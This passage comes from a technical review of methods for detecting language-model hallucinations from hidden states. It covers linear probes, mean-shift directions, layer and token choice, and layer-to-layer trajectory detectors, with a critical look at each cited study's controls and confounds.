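Oblovatny and colleagues also tried to avoid using hallucination labels by selecting heads on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Heads chosen on the SNLI inference dataset scored 0.94 on SQuAD for Llama-2-13B and 0.86 for Mistral, but 0.54 for Llama-2-7B. Heads chosen on MNLI, another inference dataset, scored between 0.40 and 0.43 for all three models, which is worse than guessing. Without hallucination labels, it isn't obvious how to tell in advance which inference dataset will work.

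Distance from the prompt is also an imperfect measure of whether an answer is supported. An answer that takes the wrong date from the right document may stay close to the prompt, and a valid conclusion may move away from it if it uses words the prompt doesn't.

### Probes trained on both kinds of answer

Scoring responses by their distance from one reference set treats a departure in any direction as a possible sign of hallucination. In the first example above, (2, 0) and (−2, 0) get the same score, even if hallucinated answers tend to lie to the right and unusually careful ones to the left. A probe can learn this difference from labelled answers. It can give one entry a positive weight and another a negative one, and largely ignore a direction in which answers vary widely for unrelated reasons, such as their topic.

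Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, introduced an early and influential probe called SAPLMA. The study is about false statements rather than lies, despite its title. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They then ran each sentence through a language model and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to classify the sentence as true or false from the hidden state of its last token.

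To stop the classifier from simply learning facts about one topic, the researchers trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Of the five layers they tried in each model, the best had an average accuracy of 71% for OPT-6.7B (layer 20 of 32) and 83% for Llama-2-7B (layer 16). Accuracy varied widely by topic. With Llama, the classifier was right on 92% of sentences about cities but only 69% of those about chemical elements. With sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, the same classifier reached only 54%, so the wording of these sentences apparently carried little information about whether they were true.

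The probe was less accurate on sentences that OPT had written. Azaria and Mitchell gave the model a true statement, let it write the next one, and had three people check the 245 resulting sentences. A probe trained on the supplied sentences classified only 60% of these correctly at layer 20, and the best layer was now 28, with 64%. Part of the problem was the threshold, since the probe labelled about 70% of the sentences true when just under half were. Tuning the threshold on some of the new sentences raised accuracy at layer 28 to 71%. The AUROC at that layer, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.76.

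### The difference between two averages

Later researchers built much more elaborate probes than SAPLMA. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked whether the complexity was necessary. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets: TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on supplied information. Each prompt came with ready-made factual and hallucinated answers. The models read these answers, and the researchers recorded the hidden state of the last token.

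The mean shift is the average hallucinated state minus the average factual state, *δ* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀. The simplest possible probe measures how far a hidden state lies along this one direction. Lee and colleagues compared it with classifiers that use more of the hidden state, and averaged the AUROCs over all nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
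| Mean shift plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, regularised | 0.952 |
| Hidden states with the mean shift removed | 0.499 |

A single direction containing less than 3% of the total variance therefore separates the two groups fairly well. Lee and colleagues take the last row as proof that this direction is necessary, but that result is almost guaranteed for a linear classifier. Removing the component along *δ* from every hidden state gives the two groups the same average, so any weighted sum of the entries also has the same average in both. The fall to 0.499 does not show that the other 4,000 or so directions are useless, and the rise from 0.834 to 0.952 shows that they help a good deal.

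A direction can help separate hallucinated answers from factual ones even if the two groups have the same average along it. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 1 for hallucinated answers and 0 for factual ones, plus some noise that depends on the topic, and the second entry contains only that same noise. The mean shift points along the first entry alone, where the noise makes the two groups overlap. Subtracting the second entry from the first removes the noise and separates the groups perfectly.

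Linear discriminant analysis performs this kind of subtraction systematically. Instead of *δ*, it uses the direction *Σ*⁻¹*δ*, where *Σ* is now the covariance within each group. This again requires estimating millions of numbers from a few thousand examples. Shrinkage reduces the difficulty by mixing the estimated matrix with a simpler one that treats all entries of the hidden state as varying equally and independently. With shrinkage, the analysis reached 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between the one-direction probe and the best classifier. Regularised logistic regression handles the same difficulty by penalising large weights.

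From this, Lee and colleagues conclude that noisy covariance estimates are the main problem for elaborate probes, and that these probes don't find any hidden curved boundary. Two other results support this conclusion. The covariance matrices of the factual and hallucinated groups were very similar on TruthfulQA, and a neural network with 256 hidden units never differed from logistic regression by more than 0.002. None of the more complicated designs did better either. A classifier using the differences between adjacent layers scored 0.81, and one using changes in the vector's length across layers scored 0.77. These were simplified designs made for the comparison, so the results don't show how well published trajectory detectors work, least of all on text that a model is generating.

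The probe might only be detecting how the answers are written. Length doesn't explain its score, since Lee and colleagues found that length alone gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61, and removing its influence changed the probe's score by at most 0.003. Vocabulary or style still could, and in the 22-method audit by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, a score that used only the text reached 0.98 on HaluEval.

Some evidence suggests that the direction *δ* affects a model's answers. Qwen did worse on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions when the researchers pushed its hidden states along *δ*, and better when they removed the direction. This makes it less likely that the direction's detection score is purely an artefact of wording, though part of it still could be.

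The direction of the mean shift also differs between datasets. Lee and colleagues compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 0 when two directions are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.849 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. Between datasets it averaged 0.116, which is above the 0.013 expected for random directions but still means the directions were close to perpendicular. A probe trained on one dataset and adapted with 500 examples from another averaged an AUROC of 0.70 on Mistral, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on the target dataset.

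They think this pattern arises because each dataset contains a different type of hallucination. But it could also be an artefact of how each dataset was made, which the split cannot rule out. Both halves of TruthfulQA share the same authors, format and style of false answer, so an artefact would also produce high similarity within the dataset and low similarity between datasets. A better test would compare datasets from different sources that contain the same type of hallucination.

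Lee and colleagues explicitly limit their claims to paired, supplied text, and they ran a small experiment to show why. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 817 TruthfulQA questions itself, giving 447 factual and 370 hallucinated answers. A probe had reached 0.943 on the supplied answers. The mean shift computed from those answers scored 0.477 when applied to the model's own. The mean shift computed from the model's own answers had a cosine similarity of −0.095 with the original shift, so the two were nearly perpendicular. A monitor fitted to the supplied answers would therefore have been useless on the model's own answers to the same questions. The experiment leaves open how well a probe trained on the model's own answers would do.

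### Choosing the layer and the token

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained probes on models' own answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions from five datasets, with each answer limited to 30 tokens. If an answer didn't exactly match the reference, a language model judged whether it was correct. The researchers then trained a small neural network on the last token's hidden state at every layer. The best layer was always somewhere in the middle of the stack, but its exact position varied with the model and the dataset.

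Trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best one gives an inflated score, since a real monitor's layer has to be chosen beforehand. Wang and colleagues therefore compared rules for choosing it. One rule picks the layer where the probe has the lowest error on held-out examples. Others are based on the gradients from training, or on how sharply the path of hidden states turns from token to token.

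Wang and colleagues' own rule uses intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two. One can estimate it from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours, which become nearly equal as the dimension grows. In these models, intrinsic dimension tended to peak in the middle layers and often again near the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects meaning and the later one reflects the surface detail needed to choose the next token. Their rule picks the first peak that is not soon followed by a higher dimension.

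These are the average AUROCs over the five question-answering datasets:

| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most consistent training gradients | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Straightest path from token to token | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Lowest error on held-out examples | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| First effective peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.73 | 0.85 |

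A poor choice of layer lowered the score of Llama's probe by 0.13, more than many of the differences between competing detectors. On these questions, the new rule for choosing a layer was barely better than choosing by held-out error. Its advantage was clearer on summaries, where it scored 0.61 for Llama and 0.77 for Mistral, compared with 0.59 and 0.71 for held-out error. The rule needs no labels, but training the probe does, so anyone training one could also use held-out labelled examples to choose the layer.

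The choice of layer mattered less for the supplied answers in the mean-shift study, where the last layer gave 0.918, the middle layer 0.941 and the best layer 0.952. Lee and colleagues also averaged the predictions of five probes, at the layers that did best in cross-validation on the training data, and got 0.954. This is a negligible gain over the best single layer, but averaging doesn't require knowing that layer in advance.

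Detection also depends on which token's hidden state is used. Most probes use the last token, because its hidden state can draw on the whole answer. Wang and colleagues found that this is often a poor choice. Llama tended to keep writing until the 30-token limit, repeating itself or straying from the question, so the last token could be part of an unrelated sentence. Earlier work had found the strongest signal at the tokens that state the answer, but finding those requires knowing the answer or using another model to locate it.

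A simpler solution was to cut each answer after its first sentence and use the token there. At the selected layers, the variance between Llama's correct and incorrect answers, relative to the variance within each group, grew by a factor of 8 to 21 across the five datasets, though it remained small. AUROC rose for every method tested, and rose more for Llama than for Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence anyway. Detectors based on token probabilities or on the similarity of sampled answers also improved, so the benefit was not specific to hidden states, and much of it came from removing irrelevant text.

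Cutting an answer short can also change whether it is right. When asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama first answered no, then noted that both were American and concluded yes. The first sentence is wrong but the full answer reaches the right conclusion, so the two need different labels.

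## Experiments on how a representation changes from layer to layer

A probe on one layer ignores how the hidden state got there. Researchers who study the route borrow their terms from the physics of motion. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, define the main ones. The displacement at a layer is the change that the layer makes to the hidden state, Δ*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ + 1) − *h*(ℓ). Velocity is the length of the displacement, *v*(ℓ) = ‖Δ*h*(ℓ)‖, and acceleration is the change in velocity from one layer to the next, *v*(ℓ) − *v*(ℓ − 1). Arc length is the sum of the velocities over all layers, which is the total distance travelled. Directional curvature is the cosine similarity between two successive displacements:

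*κ*(ℓ) = Δ*h*(ℓ) · Δ*h*(ℓ − 1) / (‖Δ*h*(ℓ)‖ ‖Δ*h*(ℓ − 1)‖)

The name "curvature" is misleading, because a higher value means a straighter path. A value of 1 means that the path continues straight, 0 means that it turns at a right angle, and −1 means that it reverses.

Take one path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and another through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0):

| Measure | Straight path | Bent path |
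|---|---|---|
| Displacements | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (1, −1) |
| Velocities | 1, 1 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |
| Directional curvature | 1 | 0 |
| Arc length | 2 | 2.83 |

The two paths have the same endpoints, so arc length can distinguish them but a location signal from the first or last layer can't. A location signal from the middle layer can also distinguish them, because one path is at (1, 0) there and the other is at (1, 1).

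### What differences between layers can add

The same holds for real detectors. Suppose a linear probe applies weights *w* to the change between layers 10 and 20. Its score is

*w* · (*h*(20) − *h*(10)) = *w* · *h*(20) + (−*w*) · *h*(10)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the concatenation of the two layers, meaning their hidden states placed end to end in one vector. Every linear probe on differences can be rewritten this way without changing any response's score, so it has no information that a probe on the concatenation lacks. A probe on the concatenation can also use where the path began, which differences leave out. For example, a step from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and a step from (5, 5) to (6, 5) have the same displacement.

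The inter-layer difference probe of Hussain and Kantarcioglu uses all six differences between four layers, but only three are independent. For example, the change from the first of these layers to the third is the change from the first to the second plus the change from the second to the third. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's input has 49,164 numbers per response, and about half of them are sums or differences of the others.

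Velocities and angles could improve a linear probe, because they involve squares and products that such a probe cannot compute from the concatenated states. A non-linear classifier with the same hidden states could still learn them, given enough examples.

Differences can also help a linear probe in practice, because of regularisation. Suppose an entry of the hidden state equals *c* at layer 10 and *c* + *s* at layer 20, where *c* depends on the topic and has a standard deviation of 10, and *s* indicates hallucination and has a standard deviation of 1. Researchers usually rescale every input to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting a probe. A probe on the difference recovers *s* with a weight of 1, but a probe on the concatenation needs weights of about −10 and 10 to cancel *c*. Regularised logistic regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the difference and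 about 200 for the concatenation, so the probe on the concatenation may lose much of the signal. Taking the difference would remove the useful information if it were in *c* instead.

If a probe performs better on the differences between layers' hidden states than on the concatenated states, the reason could be only that subtraction puts the data in a convenient form. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared the two and attributed most of their probe's performance to the choice of upper layers.

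### Scores from the length and shape of a path

The simplest trajectory detectors compute one or two numbers from the path and need no training. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) average the hidden states of an answer's tokens at each layer, which gives one path per answer. Their length score is the average step length divided by the straight-line distance from the first layer to the last. In the example above, this score is 0.5 for the straight path and 0.71 for the bent one. Their angle score is the average angle between the hidden states of neighbouring layers, measured from the origin, divided by the angle between the first and last.

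Wang and colleagues computed both scores on Qwen2-7B-Instruct's own answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Correct answers had longer relative paths and smaller relative angles, so the simpler of their two combined scores subtracts the angle from the length. They connect this pattern to a theory of human thought in which careful reasoning takes a longer route than intuition. The method needs no labels to run, but they chose the direction of the score by comparing labelled correct and incorrect answers from four of the six datasets they later tested on.

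Damirchi and colleagues tested velocity, acceleration, curvature and related measures on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, using four multiple-choice benchmarks. They chose the decision rules with the correct answers in view, which made the test generous to every measure. Velocity did best, and on some datasets it picked the right answer more often than ranking the candidates by Llama's probabilities did. No measure did this consistently, and the results for Qwen were even more erratic. Using only the answer's tokens, only the last token or an average over tokens made the results worse.

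Studies disagree on which shape of path goes with a correct answer. Wang and colleagues describe the paths of correct answers as more convoluted, while Damirchi and colleagues illustrate their idea with correct paths that are smoother than incorrect ones. Both could be right, because the two studies normalise paths differently, and only Wang and colleagues used answers that the model had written. In *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026), hallucinated answers to questions often showed a burst of movement within a narrow band of layers, but others showed diffuse movement that overlapped with that of sound answers.

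The curvature of the path that hidden states take through the layers also depends on the kind of prompt. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports curvature values of 0.71 to 0.83 for reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for prompts that varied only in wording, across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. If a model makes more mistakes on reasoning problems, a curvature score could therefore get a high pooled AUROC on a mixed test set just by separating those problems from the rest.

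Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, estimate uncertainty from how quickly each token's hidden state approaches its final state. They take the cosine similarity *s*(ℓ) between the hidden states at layer ℓ and the last layer, plot it against depth and find the knee, the layer *τ* at which the smoothed curve bends most sharply. The stability score is 1 minus the variance of *s* before the knee, and the convergence score is the average slope after it. The detector adds the two scores with equal weight and combines the results across tokens using the model's attention weights. High values are meant to indicate confidence.

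The convergence score uses less of the path than its name suggests. The last layer's similarity to itself is 1, and the steps of an average slope cancel except for the two ends, so in a model with *L* layers the score equals

(1 − *s*(*τ*)) / (*L* − *τ*)

In a 32-layer model with the knee at layer 20, a similarity of 0.4 at the knee gives a score of 0.05, while a similarity of 0.95 gives 0.004. A token that has almost settled by the knee therefore counts as poorly converged, although Bu and colleagues started from the observation that confident predictions settle early.

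The tests used answers generated by Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The method's AUROC on four question-answering datasets ranged from 0.62 to 0.84. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it was 0.84, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for the best of the other uncertainty estimates. For the same model on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, it was 0.71, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy. The method's score had almost no correlation with semantic entropy (at most 0.14), so the two might work well together.

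But neither part of the score worked well alone. For the largest Qwen model on the conversational questions of CoQA, the stability score reached 0.51 and the convergence score 0.47, while the full method reached 0.77. Two useless scores can make a useful sum if each contains noise that the other cancels, but Bu and colleagues do not show that this happens, so it is still hard to say what the method detects.

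In *The Geometry of Truth*, Mir (2025) found no difference in movement between factual and hallucinated statements supplied to GPT-2. Some statements came from TruthfulQA and others were written for the study, such as the claim that water boils at 150 °C at sea level. Both groups had an average velocity of 0.263 and a cosine between successive displacements, which Mir calls acceleration, of 0.342.

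Mir's detector, Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics, compares the hidden states at every layer with a vector from a separate sentence encoder, a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Two small networks first map the hidden states and the vector into a shared space. Mir trained these networks on labelled examples to give factual statements a high similarity and hallucinated ones a low similarity. As intended, the final-layer similarity after training averaged 0.86 for factual statements and −0.29 for hallucinated ones. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a probe on the final layer and 0.86 for semantic entropy.

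The encoder's vector, which Mir calls the "ground truth", represents the statement under test, even when that statement is false. Similarity to this vector is therefore not similarity to the truth. Removing velocity and acceleration lowered the AUROC only to 0.94, whereas removing the similarity lowered it to 0.81. A classifier that uses the sentence encoder alone would be an obvious control, since its vectors can reflect the wording of each statement. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.92 is also hard to reconcile with the reported validation accuracy of about 0.73, averaged over the two classes.

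### Truth as a Trajectory

Velocity measures the size of each change but not its direction. After the simple measures proved inconsistent, Damirchi and colleagues trained a classifier on the displacements themselves. The model reads a question followed by one candidate answer. The detector then arranges the displacements in one sequence, with all the layers of the first token, then all the layers of the second, and so on. A text of 50 tokens in a 32-layer model gives about 1,600 displacements. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, then estimates the probability that the candidate is correct.

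For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state at the middle layer. They trained both detectors on one dataset at a time and tested them on nine, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column gives the LSTM's lead on the other datasets when BoolQ and StoryCloze are left out:

| Trained on | Probe, same dataset | LSTM, same dataset | Probe, other datasets | LSTM, other datasets | LSTM's lead without the two |
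|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 75.3 | 82.2 | 70.5 | 79.3 | 2.1 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 84.0 | 89.1 | 71.0 | 76.3 | −0.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 83.2 | 90.8 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 6.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 85.1 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 88.6 | 92.5 | 62.6 | 68.9 | 4.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 | −6.6 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 81.6 | 80.9 | 69.1 | 73.9 | −0.9 |
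| SocialIQA (social situations) | 69.3 | 66.2 | 59.2 | 64.9 | 0.8 |

The LSTM transferred better than the probe from every training dataset, by an average of 5.7 points. The choice of layer doesn't explain this gap, because using the best layer in the upper half of the model would have raised the probe's average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points in the three cases the researchers checked.

Most of the lead, however, comes from two test sets, BoolQ and StoryCloze, in which the model chooses between two endings to a short story. Without them, the average lead shrinks from 5.7 points to 0.8, and the probe transfers better in three of the eight cases. The BoolQ result is also strange, because an LSTM trained on the science questions of ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%. A quirk in the format of the candidates might explain this, since a shared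 signature of valid reasoning would not obviously make training on ARC-Challenge work better than training on BoolQ. The result therefore needs checking before anyone relies on the average.

The results for Qwen2.5-14B on four datasets are more convincing. An LSTM trained on ARC-Easy beat the probe by 6.6 points on OpenBookQA and 9.1 points on ARC-Challenge, and neither comparison used StoryCloze.

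None of this shows that movement matters, because the LSTM had every token and every layer, while the probe had one token at one layer. A fairer comparison gives the same LSTM the raw hidden states in place of the displacements. Damirchi and colleagues did this for three training sets. These are the accuracies on the other datasets:

| Trained on | Linear probe | LSTM on hidden states | LSTM on displacements |
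|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 83.6 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 69.9 | 76.8 |
| Average | 68.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 |

Without displacements, the LSTM scored an average of 7.8 points higher than the probe, and adding displacements raised its score by another 0.8. Displacements helped a good deal after training on OpenBookQA, made no real difference after ARC-Easy and lowered the score after ARC-Challenge. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that OpenBookQA differs because its prompts include a relevant fact, and that a detector of raw hidden states learns too much from those extra words. This is plausible because subtracting neighbouring layers removes whatever stays constant between them. However, subtraction can't remove all traces of the extra words, because each layer computes its update from a hidden state that contains information about them.

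The results were similar when the researchers trained the detectors to recognise toxic text and tested them on a new dataset. In four models, displacements scored between 1.2 points lower and 2.2 points higher than raw hidden states, while both versions of the LSTM beat the linear probe by 2 to 19 points.

They also tested whether the order of the displacements matters. A second network processed each displacement separately and averaged the results, which lowered accuracy on the other datasets by 4 to 6 points. But this network also received no information about which layer or token each displacement came from. An update that is normal at layer 5 may be unusual at layer 30, and a detector could use that difference without tracking how the displacements follow one another. Labelling each displacement with its layer and token would show whether accuracy fell because this information was missing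 or because the displacements were processed separately.

Finally, they gave the LSTM only part of the grid. With the displacements at a single middle layer, its accuracy on other datasets was 70.4% after training on ARC-Challenge and 70.8% after training on ARC-Easy. With the last token's displacements at every layer, it was 73.7% and 76.1%. The 76.1% is almost the same as the 76.3% from the full grid.

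All these tests used supplied candidate answers, and Damirchi and colleagues leave tests on a model's own reasoning to future work. Judging candidates is close to answering a multiple-choice question, which the model can already do. A hallucination detector has to work on an answer the model generated, often because it assigned that answer a high probability.

### More layers, more tokens or movement

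Other trajectory detectors raise the same difficulty, because they usually use more of the grid than the detectors they are compared with. *HD-NDEs* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) follows the path from token to token within one layer, usually the last, so it is not strictly a layer-to-layer method. It fits a neural differential equation, in which a neural network gives the velocity at each point and a numerical solver computes the resulting path. A classifier then uses that path to classify the statement. In one version, the starting point determines the whole path. In a second, each new token changes the path's direction, and a third adds random noise.

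A probe on the last token can miss an error near the start of a sentence. To test this, the researchers took true–false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and used GPT-4o to write opposites with small changes in wording, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." On statements about inventions, processed by Gemma-2-9B, Azaria and Mitchell's probe had an AUROC of 0.59, while the version steered by new tokens reached 0.84. Across models and topics, the average gain over earlier probes was more than 14 points.

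The gains were much smaller on question answering, where the trained methods were within 8 points of one another for every model and dataset. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B, for example, the old probe scored 0.875 and the best differential equation scored 0.883. For these datasets, Li and colleagues had picked the pairs of correct and incorrect answers that differed most in wording, which made them easy for every probe.

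The larger gains on the true–false statements may come from reading every token. An LSTM and a plain classifier on the average of the same token states would both have been useful controls. Also, if most of the false statements contain an added "not", a detector that reads every token can find that word. The advantage carried over to a new topic, though a detector of added negations would carry over in the same way. With Vicuna-13B, detectors trained on companies, facts and cities scored 0.80 to 0.84 on inventions, compared with 0.65 for the old probe.

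Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MultiHaluDet*, come closer to a test of layers alone. Their detector samples 32 layers and describes each by summary statistics of its hidden states, such as their length, spread and extreme values. It also uses the model's next-token probabilities and a few measures of how the length changes with depth. An attention network and an ensemble of six conventional classifiers turn all this into a score. The researchers then replaced the sequence of layers with a static representation of the final layer:

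| Version | HaluEval, Mistral-7B | HaluEval, Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Final layer only | 0.933 | 0.937 | 0.926 | 0.930 |

From the loss of about 5 points, the researchers concluded that the way a model arrives at an answer carries signals that the final state has lost. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of change between layers, because it also removes 31 layers and keeps only the final one, which is often poor for detection. A detector that used only the best middle layer might lose much less, even though it would also ignore change. A better test would keep all 32 layers and remove only the measures of change, or compare the detector with an equally flexible one that scores each layer separately and adds up the results. *ICR Probe* (2025) would need the same controls, since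 it has a similar design, with one number per layer for how that layer updates the running total.

The high scores may be due in large part to the data. For TriviaQA, the correct answers were the dataset's reference answers, while a small model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote the incorrect ones. A detector could therefore learn to tell them apart by recognising Gemma's style. For HaluEval, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-only score had already reached 0.98.

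The lead over other methods is also unreliable. Alvi and colleagues list figures for 13 baselines, and all but one match those that Li and colleagues had already published for the same model families. If the figures were taken from that earlier work, the detectors in the TriviaQA comparison were tested on different incorrect answers, and a lead of 13 to 15 points there is weak evidence that the new method is better.

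Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, show how well a flexible detector can do without any change between layers. Despite its name, their detector reads a single intermediate layer, so it uses a location signal. A small transformer takes the hidden states of all the question's tokens at that layer, with or without those of the answer, and predicts whether the answer is correct. The models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o labelled them by comparing each with a reference. The baselines were semantic entropy and HaloScope, a hidden-state method that learns from unlabelled answers. On TriviaQA, the AUROCs were:

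| Model | Semantic entropy | HaloScope (better version) | DRIFT, question only | DRIFT, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

With the answer included, DRIFT beat both baselines in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best layer for each method. When they chose layer 19 of Qwen in advance and tested the detector on datasets it had not been trained on, AUROC was still mostly between 0.75 and 0.93.

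The version that reads only the question can only estimate how likely the model is to fail, yet it achieved most of the final score. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe the detector as a measure of uncertainty and say it can't catch errors the model learned from false training data.

A flexible classifier applied to a single layer is therefore a strong baseline on a model's own answers. Bu and colleagues compared their untrained score only with other uncertainty estimates and labelled answers by word overlap, so their results can't be compared directly with these. A test of movement between layers would need to run single-layer and movement-based detectors on the same answers, with the same labels, tokens and layers.

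## Experiments on how hidden states move from one reasoning step to the next

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one solution can run to dozens of steps. Averaging the hidden states within each step turns the solution into a path with one point per step. Researchers have used these paths to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. They have also used them to find the step where the reasoning fails, which is harder.

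### Predicting a wrong answer and locating the error

Suppose a model has to price two £40 shirts at a 25% discount. It writes that the discount is £10 per shirt (step 1), that each shirt therefore costs £20 (step 2), and that two shirts cost £40 (step 3). A detector for finished answers only has to flag the solution, but a detector for the first error has to pick step 2, since step 3 follows correctly from it. A prompt in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) similarly tells a model to find the step in its own work "where a key decision or action derailed the reasoning", which may come well before the failure is visible.

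A detector can predict a wrong answer before the reasoning contains an error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression on hidden states from Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to mathematics problems. From the first step alone, the probe predicted a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.79 on 89 problems, compared with 0.59 for a classifier using only that step's words. The first step may well have been correct, so the probe could be recognising a hard problem. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) warns that any predictor trained across different questions could be doing the same.

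To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both kinds, and the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were 0.50 and 0.45. Difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the scores, at least in the smaller model. But the probe in this comparison apparently read complete solutions, so the result doesn't show that the first step contains any information beyond difficulty.

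Studies also disagree about when the signal appears. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that correct and incorrect solutions follow similar paths in early steps and separate late. Predictions of correctness made partway through a solution reached an AUROC of up to 0.87. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the gap between right and wrong solutions was largest at the first step for Qwen2.5-3B, but grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the course of the solution for Qwen2.5-7B. The type of task may also matter. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) describes a pattern of movement in successful reasoning, which weakens on questions that mainly require knowledge.

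*Tracing the Traces* (2025) uses the total change in the hidden state from start to end, the change accumulated along the way, and how far each update moves towards the final state. A monitor can't compute the last of these exactly until the solution is finished, because it depends on the final state.

The definition of the failing step is unsettled. It could mean the first invalid step or the step after which the model no longer recovers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that a solution without backtracking is correct only if every step is correct, but a model that backtracks can repair an earlier mistake. If step 3 above had been "wait, 40 minus 10 is 30", the first error would have been harmless.

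### A projection designed to expose first errors

*Where Does Reasoning Break?*, by Alvarez and Baheri, looks for the first invalid step in a model's reasoning. Its method, GeoReason, has two detectors, which both start with the average final-layer hidden state of each step. The teacher also uses the correctness labels of the solution it is scoring, so it can't be deployed. The student learns to imitate the teacher from hidden states alone.

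The teacher first averages the correct steps of a solution, subtracts that average from every step, and divides by the spread of the correct steps. This is meant to remove the topic and style of the solution. The teacher then projects the result onto 16 directions chosen by contrastive principal component analysis, which looks for directions where one group varies and another does not. The directions are the top eigenvectors of

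*M* = *δδ*ᵀ + *C*₁ − *αC*₀

Here *δ* is the average first-error state minus the average correct state, *C*₁ and *C*₀ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and *α* sets how strongly the method penalizes directions in which correct steps vary. Suppose that along direction A, correct steps have variance 9, first errors have variance 10, and the averages are equal. Along direction B, both variances are 1 and the averages differ by 2. With *α* = 1, A scores 10 − 9 = 1 and B scores 2² + 1 − 1 = 4. The contrastive method therefore picks B, while ordinary principal component analysis would pick A because it has more variance.

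Alvarez and Baheri prove that this choice maximizes the gap between two average squared distances. Along a direction *u*, the average squared distance between a first-error state and a correct one is (*u*ᵀ*δ*)² + *u*ᵀ*C*₁*u* + *u*ᵀ*C*₀*u*. Between two correct states it is 2*u*ᵀ*C*₀*u*. The difference is *u*ᵀ*Mu* with *α* = 1, which is largest along the top eigenvectors. A large gap doesn't guarantee good detection, because the gap is absolute rather than relative to the variances. If the variances along A were 90 and 100, A would score 10 and rank above B, although B would still separate the groups far better.

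The teacher computes 22 numbers per step from the projected path. Sixteen give the position, and the other six are two versions of the distance from the centre, the velocity, the acceleration (defined here as the length of the change in displacement, so it also reflects turns), a three-step average of recent movement, and the cosine between successive displacements. A small neural network turns all 22 into a probability that the step is wrong. There is no reported version without the movement features, so the results can't show how much movement contributes.

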